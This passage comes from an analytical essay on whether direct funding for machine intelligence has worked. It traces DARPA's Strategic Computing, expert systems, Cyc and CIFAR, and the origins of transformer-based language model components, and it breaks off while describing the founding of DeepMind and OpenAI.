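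The National Research Council notes that some scholars credit the theory of hidden Markov models to L.E. Baum and J.A. Eagon, mathematicians at the Institute for Defense Analyses. James and Janet Baker brought it into the speech programme. They became interested in speech in 1970 as graduate students at Rockefeller University. Rockefeller had no experts in the subject and no suitable computer, so they moved to Carnegie Mellon, one of DARPA's main contractors, where they used hidden Markov models to build DRAGON. The approach was far from what most AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon believed in, and one later account described it as having no grammar, no knowledge base and no intelligence, "nothing but numbers". DRAGON soon began to outperform its rivals, and it was the predecessor of HARPY.

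Hidden Markov models are therefore evidence for both sides. The mathematics came from outside AI, as we would expect from step 1. But the Bakers applied it to speech inside a targeted programme, which supplied the colleagues and the computer they needed. The target helped because any method that recognised speech could meet it. IBM would probably have applied the models to speech without DARPA, since its own group made major contributions to statistical speech recognition and hired the Bakers in 1975.

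The founders of Dragon Systems had earlier built a speech recognition program at IBM that had a 1,000-word vocabulary and took about an hour to decode one sentence. They started the company in 1982, and it received a series of DARPA contracts from 1986. In 1997 Dragon released a program for personal computers that transcribed continuous speech, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984. This time its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance and held them every year on shared material. Companies and universities around the world took part and quickly adopted whatever worked best. The National Research Council adds that this may have narrowed the range of methods people tried.

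### Strategic Computing

The new speech research was part of a much bigger programme called Strategic Computing. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993, on top of its normal computing budget. The programme's stated goal was machine intelligence, and its planners imagined computers that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. It is probably the clearest case of a government directly funding something like AGI.

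Roland and Shiman began their history of the Strategic Computing Initiative at DARPA's request, but the agency's computing managers later withdrew the funding. One manager feared that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that an unfavourable one would help DARPA's enemies.

The programme began with Robert Kahn, who had helped to design the internet's basic protocols and now ran the computing office. He pictured it as a pyramid, with shared facilities for researchers at the bottom, then better chips, new kinds of computer and AI software, and machine intelligence at the top. He wanted to strengthen the whole base and see what it made possible. He often said that asking researchers to name the applications in advance was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they were going to find.

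DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had run a NASA space centre and had to get the money from Congress. He doubted that politicians would pay for a "technology base", so he insisted on three military applications with dates attached:

- For the Army, an unmanned vehicle that could drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back.
- For the Air Force, a "Pilot's Associate" that would monitor the aircraft, suggest tactics and take some spoken orders.
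- For the Navy, a battle management system that would estimate what the enemy was doing and work out possible responses.

The final plan of October 1983 contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's time lines. Cooper expected the needs of the applications to drive the technology, while Kahn expected advances in the technology to lead to applications. The plan didn't explain how engineers could design a vehicle around software that nobody had invented yet. Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, who had led the rewriting of the plan, left in 1985. At the end of that year, according to Salisbury, DARPA lost $47.5 million in budget cuts. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme. Because its direction kept changing, the programme is a less straightforward test of direct funding than its plan suggests.

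Strategic Computing doesn't seem to have deprived basic AI research of money. Federal spending on such research outside the programme rose from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988.

### Expert systems and faster computers

All three applications depended on expert systems, which use an "inference engine" to combine hand-written rules and reach a conclusion. One rule in a medical system, for example, might be that certain symptoms and a certain test result suggest a particular infection.

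Existing expert systems had about 2,000 rules and could apply 50 to 100 a second. DARPA's planners promised cooperating systems with 30,000 rules that could apply 12,000 a second. They thought a lack of computing power had been holding expert systems back, and that new computers would solve this problem.

People still had to write the rules, however powerful the computers became. MYCIN, a well-known medical system of the 1970s, took 20 person-years to produce 475 rules. At that rate, 30,000 rules would take more than 1,200 person-years. Some of the work on MYCIN went into developing the method, so later systems should have taken less, but DARPA still needed a much faster way to build them. It therefore funded a generic expert system to which engineers in any field could add their own knowledge.

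The work went to two small Californian companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, both with close links to Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford scientist who had done the most to promote expert systems. Teknowledge was to get about $1.8 million for its first two years and IntelliCorp about $1.3 million. Each company had to combine many abilities that researchers had built only separately, such as reasoning under uncertainty, planning, and explaining how it had reached a conclusion. Both produced software that other contractors used, but neither built the generic system.

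Jack Schwartz, a computer scientist who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought that expert systems worked because of clever programming for narrow problems, and that no general principle connected one success to the next. He told two companies with DARPA contracts for expert systems not to expect more money after those contracts ended.

Gwern Branwen (2018), in *ARPA and SCI*, an essay on Roland and Shiman's book, argues that computers eventually became far faster than DARPA had promised, but that nobody found a use for expert systems on them. One reason is that rules can combine in so many ways. If ten rules could apply at each step of an argument, six steps give a million possible chains of reasoning. A computer a thousand times faster can check a billion chains in the same time, but that only extends the search to nine steps. Expert systems were also hard to connect to raw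 images and sounds, which a vehicle or a cockpit assistant has to process.

### What happened to the three applications

The vehicle was the most public failure. The contractor, Martin Marietta, had to show it driving on a road at a series of demonstrations. Shadows, new asphalt, mud left by other vehicles and, in autumn, low sun glittering on pebbles in the tarmac all confused its vision system. The engineers had neither the time nor the reputation to risk a failed demonstration, so they focused more on passing the next test than on general abilities. For example, they used a method that treated the ground as flat. This is one of the clearest cases of milestones making research worse, much as Stanley and Lehman would predict. DARPA eventually cancelled the vehicle, though Carnegie Mellon continued to develop its own version.

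The Pilot's Associate went better at first. According to a history by the Good Science Project, Lockheed and McDonnell Aircraft began building it in 1986 with a combined $22 million from DARPA. Both offered to pay half the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding for a new fighter. In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the mission changed and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of calculations. The planners correctly expected faster computers within a few years, but the system never entered service.

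The Navy got two expert systems that it used for planning and analysis. Hand-written rules suit planning much better than driving, because the information is already in symbols such as ships, dates and quantities. DARPA's most famous success of this kind was DART, a logistics planner added later and used by the military in the 1991 Gulf War. Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time, reportedly said that DART had repaid 30 years of spending on AI within a few months. Branwen notes that this may reflect the cost of war, or how badly the military had been planning its logistics, as much as the value of DART. But even a modest fraction of that sum would be a very good return on one program.

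Speech research met or exceeded the programme's numerical targets. By 1987, Carnegie Mellon had a real-time system with a 1,000-word vocabulary and more than 90 per cent accuracy. By the end of the programme, researchers had reached the 10,000-word vocabulary that Roberts had wanted in 1971.

### The gains in hardware

The programme may have contributed most to parallel computing. Most computers of the time did every calculation on one processor, and engineers could see that it would soon be hard to make that processor much faster. A parallel computer divides the work among many processors. DARPA paid for several designs, including Thinking Machines Corporation's Connection Machine, which had thousands of very simple processors. Many of the designers had their experimental chips made through MOSIS, the shared manufacturing service that Strategic Computing helped support.

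These computers were hard to program, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in 1994. *Computer technology*, a 2003 review by John Alic in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that 90 per cent of the company's machines had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors. Branwen still counts parallel computing as a big success, because DARPA's contractors proved that computers with thousands of processors could work, and many later designs resemble ideas from that period. Towards the end of the programme, DARPA dropped the goal of machine intelligence and used the new computers for large scientific calculations, such as weather forecasting.

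A funder who wanted AGI in 1983 therefore helped develop a general-purpose technique that AI would need decades later. But Strategic Computing was not the main source of better hardware. Kahn and his colleagues paid little attention to the personal computer, and Roland and Shiman point out that companies competing in that market eventually spent far more on research than DARPA's billion dollars. DARPA also funded gallium arsenide chips, which were supposed to be faster than silicon ones but never replaced them.

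*Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (2004), a review in Times Higher Education by the computer scientist Jonathan Bowen, describes another missed opportunity. The programme largely ignored computer networks, even though Kahn was an expert on them, and Bowen wonders what might have happened if the money had gone there instead. The internet would probably have grown faster, but it is less clear that AGI would have come sooner, although today's language models do learn from online text.

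### Japan's Fifth Generation, Cyc and the Human Brain Project

DARPA had justified Strategic Computing to Congress partly as a response to Japan. In October 1981 the Japanese trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost more than 50 billion yen, about $400 million at the time. Its engineers chose logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them, and built parallel computers to do this quickly. The computers worked, but hardly anyone outside the project had a use for them, and the ministry eventually gave the software away. According to Branwen, most Western evaluations call the project a failure or at least a poor investment. Roland and Shiman are less critical, saying that it strengthened Japan's computing infrastructure but did not put the country ahead of the United States.

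Cyc took hand-written knowledge further than any government programme did. Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at a research consortium of American companies, and later paid for it partly with government contracts. He thought that expert systems failed outside their narrow subjects because they lacked common sense, so his staff entered everyday facts by hand, such as that a person can't be in two places at once. In 1986 he estimated that the job would take about 350 person-years. By 2017 it had taken well over 1,000, and Cyc contained more than 20 million facts and rules. It had some commercial uses but never came close to general intelligence.

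The European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023, is a weaker comparison because it was mainly neuroscience. Its founders wanted to simulate a whole human brain and hoped this would also lead to new kinds of computer. They talked of spending about €1 billion, and the final cost was about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management. Mediators agreed with much of the criticism and recommended changing how the project was run. The project produced brain atlases and shared computing tools but did not simulate a whole human brain.

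### Direction, method or hardware

These programmes may have fallen short of machine intelligence because funders directed the money, because researchers used the wrong methods, or because computers were too slow. Comparing them helps to tell these explanations apart:

| Effort | Direction from the funder | Main method | What happened as computers improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratories of the 1960s | Loose | Mostly hand-written rules and symbols | Programs still failed outside small, artificial settings |
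| Speech recognition | Tight | Statistics learned from recordings | It improved until companies could sell it |
| Generic expert systems | Tight | Hand-written rules | Little changed |
| Fifth Generation | Tight | Logic programming | Little changed |
| Cyc | Loose | Facts entered by hand | Little changed |
| Unmanned vehicle | Tight | Hand-designed vision programs | Later vehicles worked, using neural networks |

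How tightly a programme was directed explains its results least well. Speech recognition and expert systems were part of the same programme in the same years, with the same managers and similar computers, yet only speech recognition reached its targets. The 1960s laboratories and Cyc had much more freedom, but they had the same trouble with hand-written knowledge as the tightly directed programmes.

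Directing the research may still have done harm indirectly. Cooper's applications needed technology that looked nearly ready, and expert systems seemed to be. A funder with no deadline might have been more willing to support methods that looked worse at the time. But companies and private investors shared the enthusiasm of DARPA's AI managers for expert systems and were also putting money into them.

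The method explains much more. Faster computers turned the Bakers' approach, which had needed an hour of calculation per sentence, into a product for the home, but they did very little for a generic expert system. This is probably because a statistical model can use extra computing power to learn from more recordings, whereas people still have to write each new rule for an expert system.

Hardware limits mattered most for the vehicle. Branwen says that modern neural networks cope well with the problems that defeated it, but that nobody could have trained them in the 1980s. He traces today's self-driving cars to the failed vehicles through the DARPA Grand Challenge, a later series of robot races. If he is right, DARPA's funding did eventually lead to the technology it wanted, but decades late.

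Roland and Shiman attribute Strategic Computing's failure to "want of connection". A manager can plan how to fit together the parts of a moon rocket because engineers know roughly how to build each one. In Strategic Computing, researchers still had to invent some of the parts, so no plan could connect them in advance. Roland and Shiman conclude that research at this stage should aim for a broad range of capabilities and leave it to others to combine them. They also consider Kahn's view of the programme more realistic than Cooper's.

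Branwen thinks Roland and Shiman spend too much time on managers. He argues that gallium arsenide, expert systems and robots failed because they were too hard or needed computers that didn't exist, and that different personnel wouldn't have helped. An agency like DARPA can "surf" a technology that is already developing and fill in gaps that others have missed, but it usually can't make one work before its time. He seems to be right about the AI software, since even perfectly connected parts would have included expert systems that didn't work. Roland and Shiman's advice is still sensible for a funder who doesn't know which part will fail.

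Alic thinks it is misleading to call Strategic Computing a failure, because nobody has a good way to measure a programme with so many different aims, and some of its results might appear only much later. This is fair to the programme as a whole, but for someone who only wanted machine intelligence, logistics software and parallel computers were at best stepping stones, and it is hard to know how much they sped up its development.

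DARPA probably wouldn't have done much better by spending the billion on neural networks instead. Branwen cites Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of the method, on why they didn't work well in the 1980s: computers were thousands of times too slow, datasets were thousands of times too small, and researchers had some of the technical details wrong. Money could have fixed the details and perhaps helped with the data. But if computers double in speed every two years, they take about 20 years to become a thousand times faster, and DARPA's billion was small next to what the computer industry was already spending to make that happen.

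## Where the components of today's AI models came from

By 2012, the slow computers, small datasets and technical mistakes that had held neural networks back in the 1980s were no longer a problem. Video game players had paid for the faster chips, the data came from the web, and a few unfashionable academics had fixed the mistakes.

### What a large language model is made of

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from other tokens, so the numbers for "bank" can reflect whether "river" or "loan" came earlier. A small neural network then transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the program calculates a probability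 for every possible next token, picks one and repeats the process.

A model's output depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Developers run the model on enormous amounts of text and use backpropagation to adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to whatever came next in the text. They then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

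The table also includes convolutional networks and the ImageNet dataset. Text-only models use neither, but in 2012 they convinced many researchers that large neural networks were worth building.

| Component | What it does | Who developed it, and who paid | Aim at the time | Did the developers foresee its use in general AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Works out how to change every weight | Several people independently; the US Navy and a charity supported the best-known version | Explaining how networks like the brain could learn | Some did |
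| Convolutional networks | Recognise a pattern anywhere in an image | Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, then Yann LeCun in Toronto and at Bell Laboratories; mostly their employers | Vision and reading handwriting | Partly |
| Graphics processors and CUDA | Do many simple calculations at once | Nvidia; its customers and shareholders | Video games, then scientific computing | No |
| ImageNet | Supplies labelled photographs | Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton and Stanford; her research budget | Better computer vision | No |
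| Attention | Combines information from the most relevant words | Researchers in Montreal; mostly Canadian public funders | Translation | No |
| Transformer | Arranges attention and small networks in layers | Google | Better translation with less training | Partly |
| Web text | Supplies examples of language | Everyone who writes online | Communication | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Makes rewarded actions more likely | Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, among others; the US Air Force and other public funders | Machines that learn from experience | Yes |

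### Backpropagation and convolutional networks

Training a network means finding better weights. *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, a set of slides by Hinton, describes an inefficient way to do this: change one weight slightly, run the network on some examples, and keep the change if the answers improve. A network with 60 million weights would need 60 million runs just to try each weight once.

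Backpropagation gets the same information about every weight from one forward pass and one backward pass. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the input is 2, a is 3 and b is 0.5, the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the output is 2 too low. The number reaching b was 6, so the signal for changing b is 2 × 6 = 12. To get the signal for a, the program passes the error back through b, giving 2 × 0.5 = 1, and multiplies that by the input to get 2. If it then raises each weight by a hundredth of its signal, b becomes 0.62, a becomes 3.02, and the output rises to about 3.74. In a larger network, the program can reuse the error it has already passed back to get the signals for many earlier weights, which saves a huge amount of calculation.

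Researchers invented backpropagation several times. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), an essay on how the available machines affect research, lists versions from 1963, 1976 and the 1980s. The 1976 paper, by the mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa, was about how rounding errors build up in long calculations.

The version of backpropagation that caught on came out of psychology. *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, describes how cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, revived neural networks in the 1980s after AI researchers had largely rejected them. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. In their best-known paper, they thanked the Office of Naval Research, which had once funded Whirlwind, and the System Development Foundation, a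 private charity. The San Diego work fits the claim that decisive advances come from research with other aims less well than Linnainmaa's does, because asking how brains learn is much the same as asking how to build a machine that learns.

Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights to every part of an image, so they need far fewer weights and can recognise a shape wherever it appears. Hooker dates them to a 1982 paper by Fukushima and a colleague, and LeCun combined them with backpropagation in 1989. Banks were using his system by the mid-1990s, and at one point it read more than a tenth of all cheques deposited in the United States. But it did badly on larger and more complicated pictures, and neural networks went out of fashion again. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that it took 26 years from Hinton's 1986 result for computers to become powerful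 enough.

### From video games to AlexNet

A three-dimensional game has to calculate the colour of a huge number of points many times a second. An ordinary processor does most of its calculations one after another, while a graphics processor (GPU) has many simple units that work on different parts of the screen at the same time. Neural networks happen to need similar arithmetic. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs multiplied by its weights, independently of the others in its layer, so a GPU can process many neurons at once. Hooker cites researchers who were running neural networks on GPUs by 2004.

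In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a system that let people program its GPUs for jobs other than graphics. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped scientists would use it for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and wasn't thinking specifically about AI. Nvidia spent heavily on CUDA, by one account many billions of dollars, but few people were interested. By the end of 2008, a terrible year for most shares, Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70 per cent.

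Hinton's group used CUDA in 2009 to train a network to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. He told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused. A funder who had asked Hinton for advice that year could have learned which chips to buy three years before most of the field found out. This weakens step 2 of the argument against direct funding, the claim that nobody could have predicted which work would matter.

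Large networks also needed far more examples. Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher, arrived at Princeton in January 2007 and got an office next to the linguist Christiane Fellbaum (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind*). Li wanted to collect photographs of nearly every kind of object people come across. She took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words that Fellbaum had helped build, and found the pictures on the web.

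Li and a student calculated that checking the labels with Princeton undergraduates would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut that to two years. The finished dataset, ImageNet, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories, and Li paid three people to look at each image. A mentor told her she had taken the idea too far, and the project nearly exhausted her research budget.

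She then started an annual competition using 1.4 million of the images and 1,000 categories. A program could name five possible objects for each picture, and it made an error if none was right. The 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 winner.

In 2012 two of Hinton's students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a convolutional network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, down from about 25 per cent for the previous winner. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards. Each card had 512 processing units, and together the cards trained the network hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. AlexNet's design was close to LeCun's from the 1990s, but it had 60 million weights, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998.

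AlexNet needed the chips, the photographs and the training method together. As Understanding AI points out, even if LeCun had built a big enough supercomputer in the early 1990s, he wouldn't have had enough images to train such a network. This resembles the case where progress is √x × √y, and extra money for one ingredient achieves little while another is missing.

The games industry's main contribution was to make large neural networks cheaper to train. Hooker compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, with a paper published a year later that reported doing the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Without video games, a company as rich as Google could still have trained large neural networks, but two students and their supervisor probably couldn't have.

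### From translation to the transformer

Attention came from an attempt to fix a fault in translation software. By 2014, neural translation programs had an encoder, which compressed a sentence into one list of numbers, and a decoder, which produced the translation from that list. The list was the same length however long the sentence was, so details of long sentences tended to get lost. For example, one program started well on a sentence about doctors who can admit patients to hospital, but then translated the doctor's "status as a health care worker" as his state of health.

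Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate list of numbers for every word of the original. For each new word of the translation, their program combined these lists afresh:

c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Here h₁ is the list for the first word in its context, h₂ is the list for the second, and so on. The α's are proportions that add up to 1. To set them, a small network gives each original word a score, e, for its relevance to the word that the program is about to produce. The proportion for word j is then

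αⱼ = exp(eⱼ) / [exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + … + exp(eₙ)].

Suppose the program is translating "the man" into French and must choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'". The right choice depends on the noun. With invented scores of 1 for "the" and 2 for "man", the exponentials are about 2.7 and 7.4, so the proportions are 0.27 and 0.73. The program therefore relies mostly on "man" and can correctly choose "l'", as in "l'homme".

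The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation out of 100 by its overlap with human translations. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8 after about five days of training, and a version trained for about twice as long reached 28.5. Moses, a conventional statistical system, scored 33.3, but on sentences without unfamiliar words the best attention model narrowly beat it, by 36.2 to 35.6.

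Bahdanau and colleagues invented attention, the central idea in today's language models, for a translation program. The program needed a proportion for every pair of an original word and a translated word, which meant 900 proportions for two 30-word sentences but 100 million for two 10,000-word documents. They warned that this might limit attention's use in other tasks, and their warning is some of the best evidence for step 2.

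Their program still read words in order. A 30-word sentence took 30 steps, and since each step needed the result of the one before, a GPU couldn't do them all at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which dropped the word-by-word reading and relied on attention to connect the words. All eight authors worked on it at Google, one of them while a student at the University of Toronto.

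For each token, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, number by number, and adding up the results. It then uses the scores to mix the values. If Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one formula handles the whole sentence:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

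"Softmax" is the conversion of scores into proportions described earlier, and d is the length of each query and key. In the standard model d was 64, so the program divided every score by 8. The researchers suspected that without this division, long queries and keys would produce scores so large that the network would hardly learn from its errors.

They tested the transformer on standard English–German and English–French translation tasks. The older systems in the table are ensembles, which combine several trained models:

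| System | German score | French score | Calculations to train (German; French) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier system | 26.3 | 41.2 | 1.8 × 10²⁰; 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Convolutional system | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹; 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Small transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for each |
| Large transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for each |

The large model trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. The researchers assumed that each GPU did 9.5 trillion calculations a second, which gives the table's figure of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. That is about a fiftieth of what the convolutional system needed for French. The French result is slightly uncertain, because one passage of the paper gives it as 41.0. At that score the transformer would have beaten every earlier single model but not the ensembles.

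Vaswani and colleagues also got good results when they used the transformer to analyse English grammar, and they planned to try it on images, audio and video. So they expected it to be useful beyond translation, although they didn't discuss general intelligence. The transformer was the kind of useful tool that Norvig had talked about in 2007. Google had a commercial reason to want better translation, so no AGI funder had to pay for the transformer's development.

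### Text and reinforcement learning

Bahdanau and colleagues had about 850 million words available in both English and French. About 421 million came from the United Nations, 61 million from the European Parliament and 362 million from the web. Diplomats and politicians needed the translations for their own work, and almost certainly none of them was thinking about AI.

A model that only predicts the next token can learn from almost any writing, because it doesn't need matching translations. Developers now get much of their training text from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation founded in 2007 that copies web pages and gives the copies away. The web is the clearest example in the table of a component that AI funding did not help create.

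Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of a component that came from research aimed at machine intelligence. A program tries different actions, and training makes the ones that lead to rewards more likely. Barto and Sutton began much of the modern work at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s, on a project about whether networks of simple, neuron-like units could produce intelligent behaviour. They borrowed from the psychology of animal learning and the mathematics engineers use to control machinery, but their goal was to build machines that learn. Companies later used the method to train language models on human feedback.

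### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the "lost decades" of neural networks. In an ordinary processor, data travels to and from memory along a single channel. Large neural networks have so many weights that moving them through this channel becomes a bottleneck, however good the training method is.

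Government programmes aimed at machine intelligence did not solve the shortage of computers suited to neural networks. Hooker writes that most of the unusual computers built in the 1980s and early 1990s, including the Connection Machine and Japan's Fifth Generation machines, favoured logic programming and suited neural networks badly. A few groups made special chips for neural networks, but without a consumer market they couldn't afford to keep improving them. The software also favoured logic. LISP, which had helped AI researchers in the 1960s, was awkward for neural networks and may have held some researchers back in the 1980s.

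The history of chips supports the case for funding general infrastructure. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. A rich funder could have paid for one specialized chip, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that it would soon have lost its advantage, and the funder would have had to pay for another. Nvidia could keep developing new chips because gamers kept buying its graphics cards.

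The outcome was less random than the title of Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" suggests. Hooker cites essays from the early 1980s, which Hinton helped to edit, arguing that neural networks would need massive parallelism. Some researchers therefore knew what kind of machine they needed more than twenty years before they had it. They didn't foresee that teenagers buying graphics cards for video games would fund its development. A funder who believed these researchers would have backed the right kind of hardware much too early.

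Researchers can also choose ideas that fit the hardware. Vaswani and colleagues scored pairs of words by multiplication, rather than with a small network as Bahdanau's program did, partly because very fast code for multiplying tables of numbers already existed. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends designing algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it.

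The lottery may now favour the transformer over its rivals. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chip makers may optimise for transformers and neglect text diffusion, a different way of generating text that might prove better in the long run. Hooker gives the earlier example of capsule networks, an alternative to convolutional networks that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. She concedes that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on other hardware, so some of the ideas that seem to have lost the lottery may just be bad. Still, someone who thinks that AGI needs a different method can't rely on the chip industry to supply suitable hardware, and may have to fund it directly.

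### Researchers who wanted to build intelligence

Some of the people behind these components had larger aims than their papers suggest. In a book excerpt in Fortune (2026), Robert Wright recalls that when he wrote about Hinton for a magazine in 1984, Hinton already believed that true AI would come from neural networks. Before AlexNet, Sutskever thought that neural networks would keep improving with more data. On this reading, people who wanted to understand or build intelligence did the decisive work, and the video game industry only supplied their equipment.

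Hinton complicated this account in a talk that CIFAR reported, saying that AI researchers had wanted to solve reasoning while the neural network people "wanted to solve biology". And in an argument about funding, the funder's aim matters more than the researchers' private hopes.

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a mostly publicly funded organisation, came close to funding machine intelligence on purpose. It started a programme on AI and robotics in 1983, and CIFAR quotes Hinton as saying that its offer of a fellowship was part of the reason he moved to Canada in 1987. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a new programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its objectives were to understand how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use this to build machines "capable of learning in ways similar to humans" (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time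 CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

Most computer scientists thought this was hopeless. Mel Silverman, the CIFAR official who considered the proposal, was a physician and was impressed by how closely the rest of the group listened to Hinton. CIFAR gave them about $10 million over ten years. The programme brought together researchers, including LeCun, from different universities, and in 2005 it started a summer school with 28 students. BloombergQuint's *Apple and Its Rivals Bet Their Futures on These Men's Dreams* adds that CIFAR encouraged its researchers, who also included Sutton, to share ideas and stick to their beliefs.

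Hinton supervised AlexNet, and Bengio was a CIFAR fellow when he helped invent attention. The attention paper acknowledges support from CIFAR and other Canadian funders. CIFAR's programme supported people behind two of the most important advances of the following decade, for about a hundredth of what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing.

Both sides can cite this success. The programme counts as direct funding because part of its stated aim was to build machines that learn like people, though another part was to understand the brain. But in his slides, Hinton called the money from CIFAR and from Canada's science research council "basic research", and CIFAR let its researchers choose their methods. The programme had neither Strategic Computing's deadlines nor its military applications. Its timing was also lucky, because GPUs became easy to program three years after it began.

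CIFAR's choice to fund neural networks also makes economic sense. Very few organisations wanted to support them, while gamers and Nvidia's shareholders were already spending billions on chips, so another $10 million for chips would have changed almost nothing. The case for direct funding is strongest when experts have neglected an approach for bad reasons, but the funder has to be able to tell that the reasons are bad. Silverman seems to have done this partly by judging the people involved, and a different official might have used the same method to choose a group that failed.

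It is hard to say how much CIFAR hastened deep learning. Canada's research council also supported Hinton. In 2011, DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland that ran on GPUs, won four image recognition contests. The contests used smaller datasets than ImageNet, and few researchers changed their minds because of them. But even without CIFAR, Schmidhuber's group or another one would probably have beaten the older methods on ImageNet within a few years. Still, hastening deep learning by even one year would have been well worth CIFAR's $10 million.

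### How the count depends on the list

Of the eight components in the table, graphics processors and web text came from outside AI. Four others came from work on vision, handwriting or translation, and backpropagation and reinforcement learning came mainly from people trying to explain or build learning in general. Step 1 of the argument against direct funding therefore holds for most of these components if "other aims" includes narrower AI problems. But a funder who had simply funded good AI research would have been close to most of these advances, much as research on one disease spills over mainly to related diseases.

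These proportions depend on how one divides up the components. Two of the eight, or 25 per cent, came from outside AI. The transformer also relies on residual connections, layer normalisation, dropout and the Adam optimiser, all of which AI researchers developed to improve training. Counting each of these separately would lower the share to two of 12, or 17 per cent. Counting CUDA separately from the chips and adding WordNet and Mechanical Turk, without which Li might not have finished ImageNet, would instead raise it to five of 11, or 45 per cent.

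The table also starts from successes, as TRACES did. It leaves out unsold neural network chips and forgotten datasets and programming tools. Without knowing what those cost, we can't compare the returns on direct and general funding. CIFAR may look like a bargain partly because people don't write histories of small, adventurous programmes that produced nothing.

We also can't infer from a component's origin what would have happened without it. Backpropagation had several inventors, so losing one might have delayed it by only a few years. Other groups were also trying to get rid of step-by-step reading in 2017, and the convolutional system that the transformer beat was only two BLEU points behind on English-to-German translation. GPUs would have been harder to replace, though big companies could have used thousands of ordinary processors. The web would have been the hardest to replace, because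 no AI funder could have paid people to write it.

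## What companies founded to build AGI contributed

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic combined parts such as backpropagation, the graphics processor and the transformer into the systems that people now argue about. They did this with money that investors and donors gave them largely for that purpose. No company founded to build AGI invented any of those three parts, but the record of these companies in combining them is the best evidence for direct funding.

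### Who paid, and why

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build a general-purpose AI that would be useful for almost anything. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company reports that the investor Peter Thiel was comfortable backing it partly because the bet was so contrarian. By late 2012, Thiel found it too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. Another *Book Review* of the same history reports that Hassabis was spending half his time looking for money in California and hated it. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million.

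OpenAI began largely as an answer to Google. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. He proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI". That December, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit, said AI might in the extreme case match people at virtually every intellectual task, and announced $1 billion in commitments.

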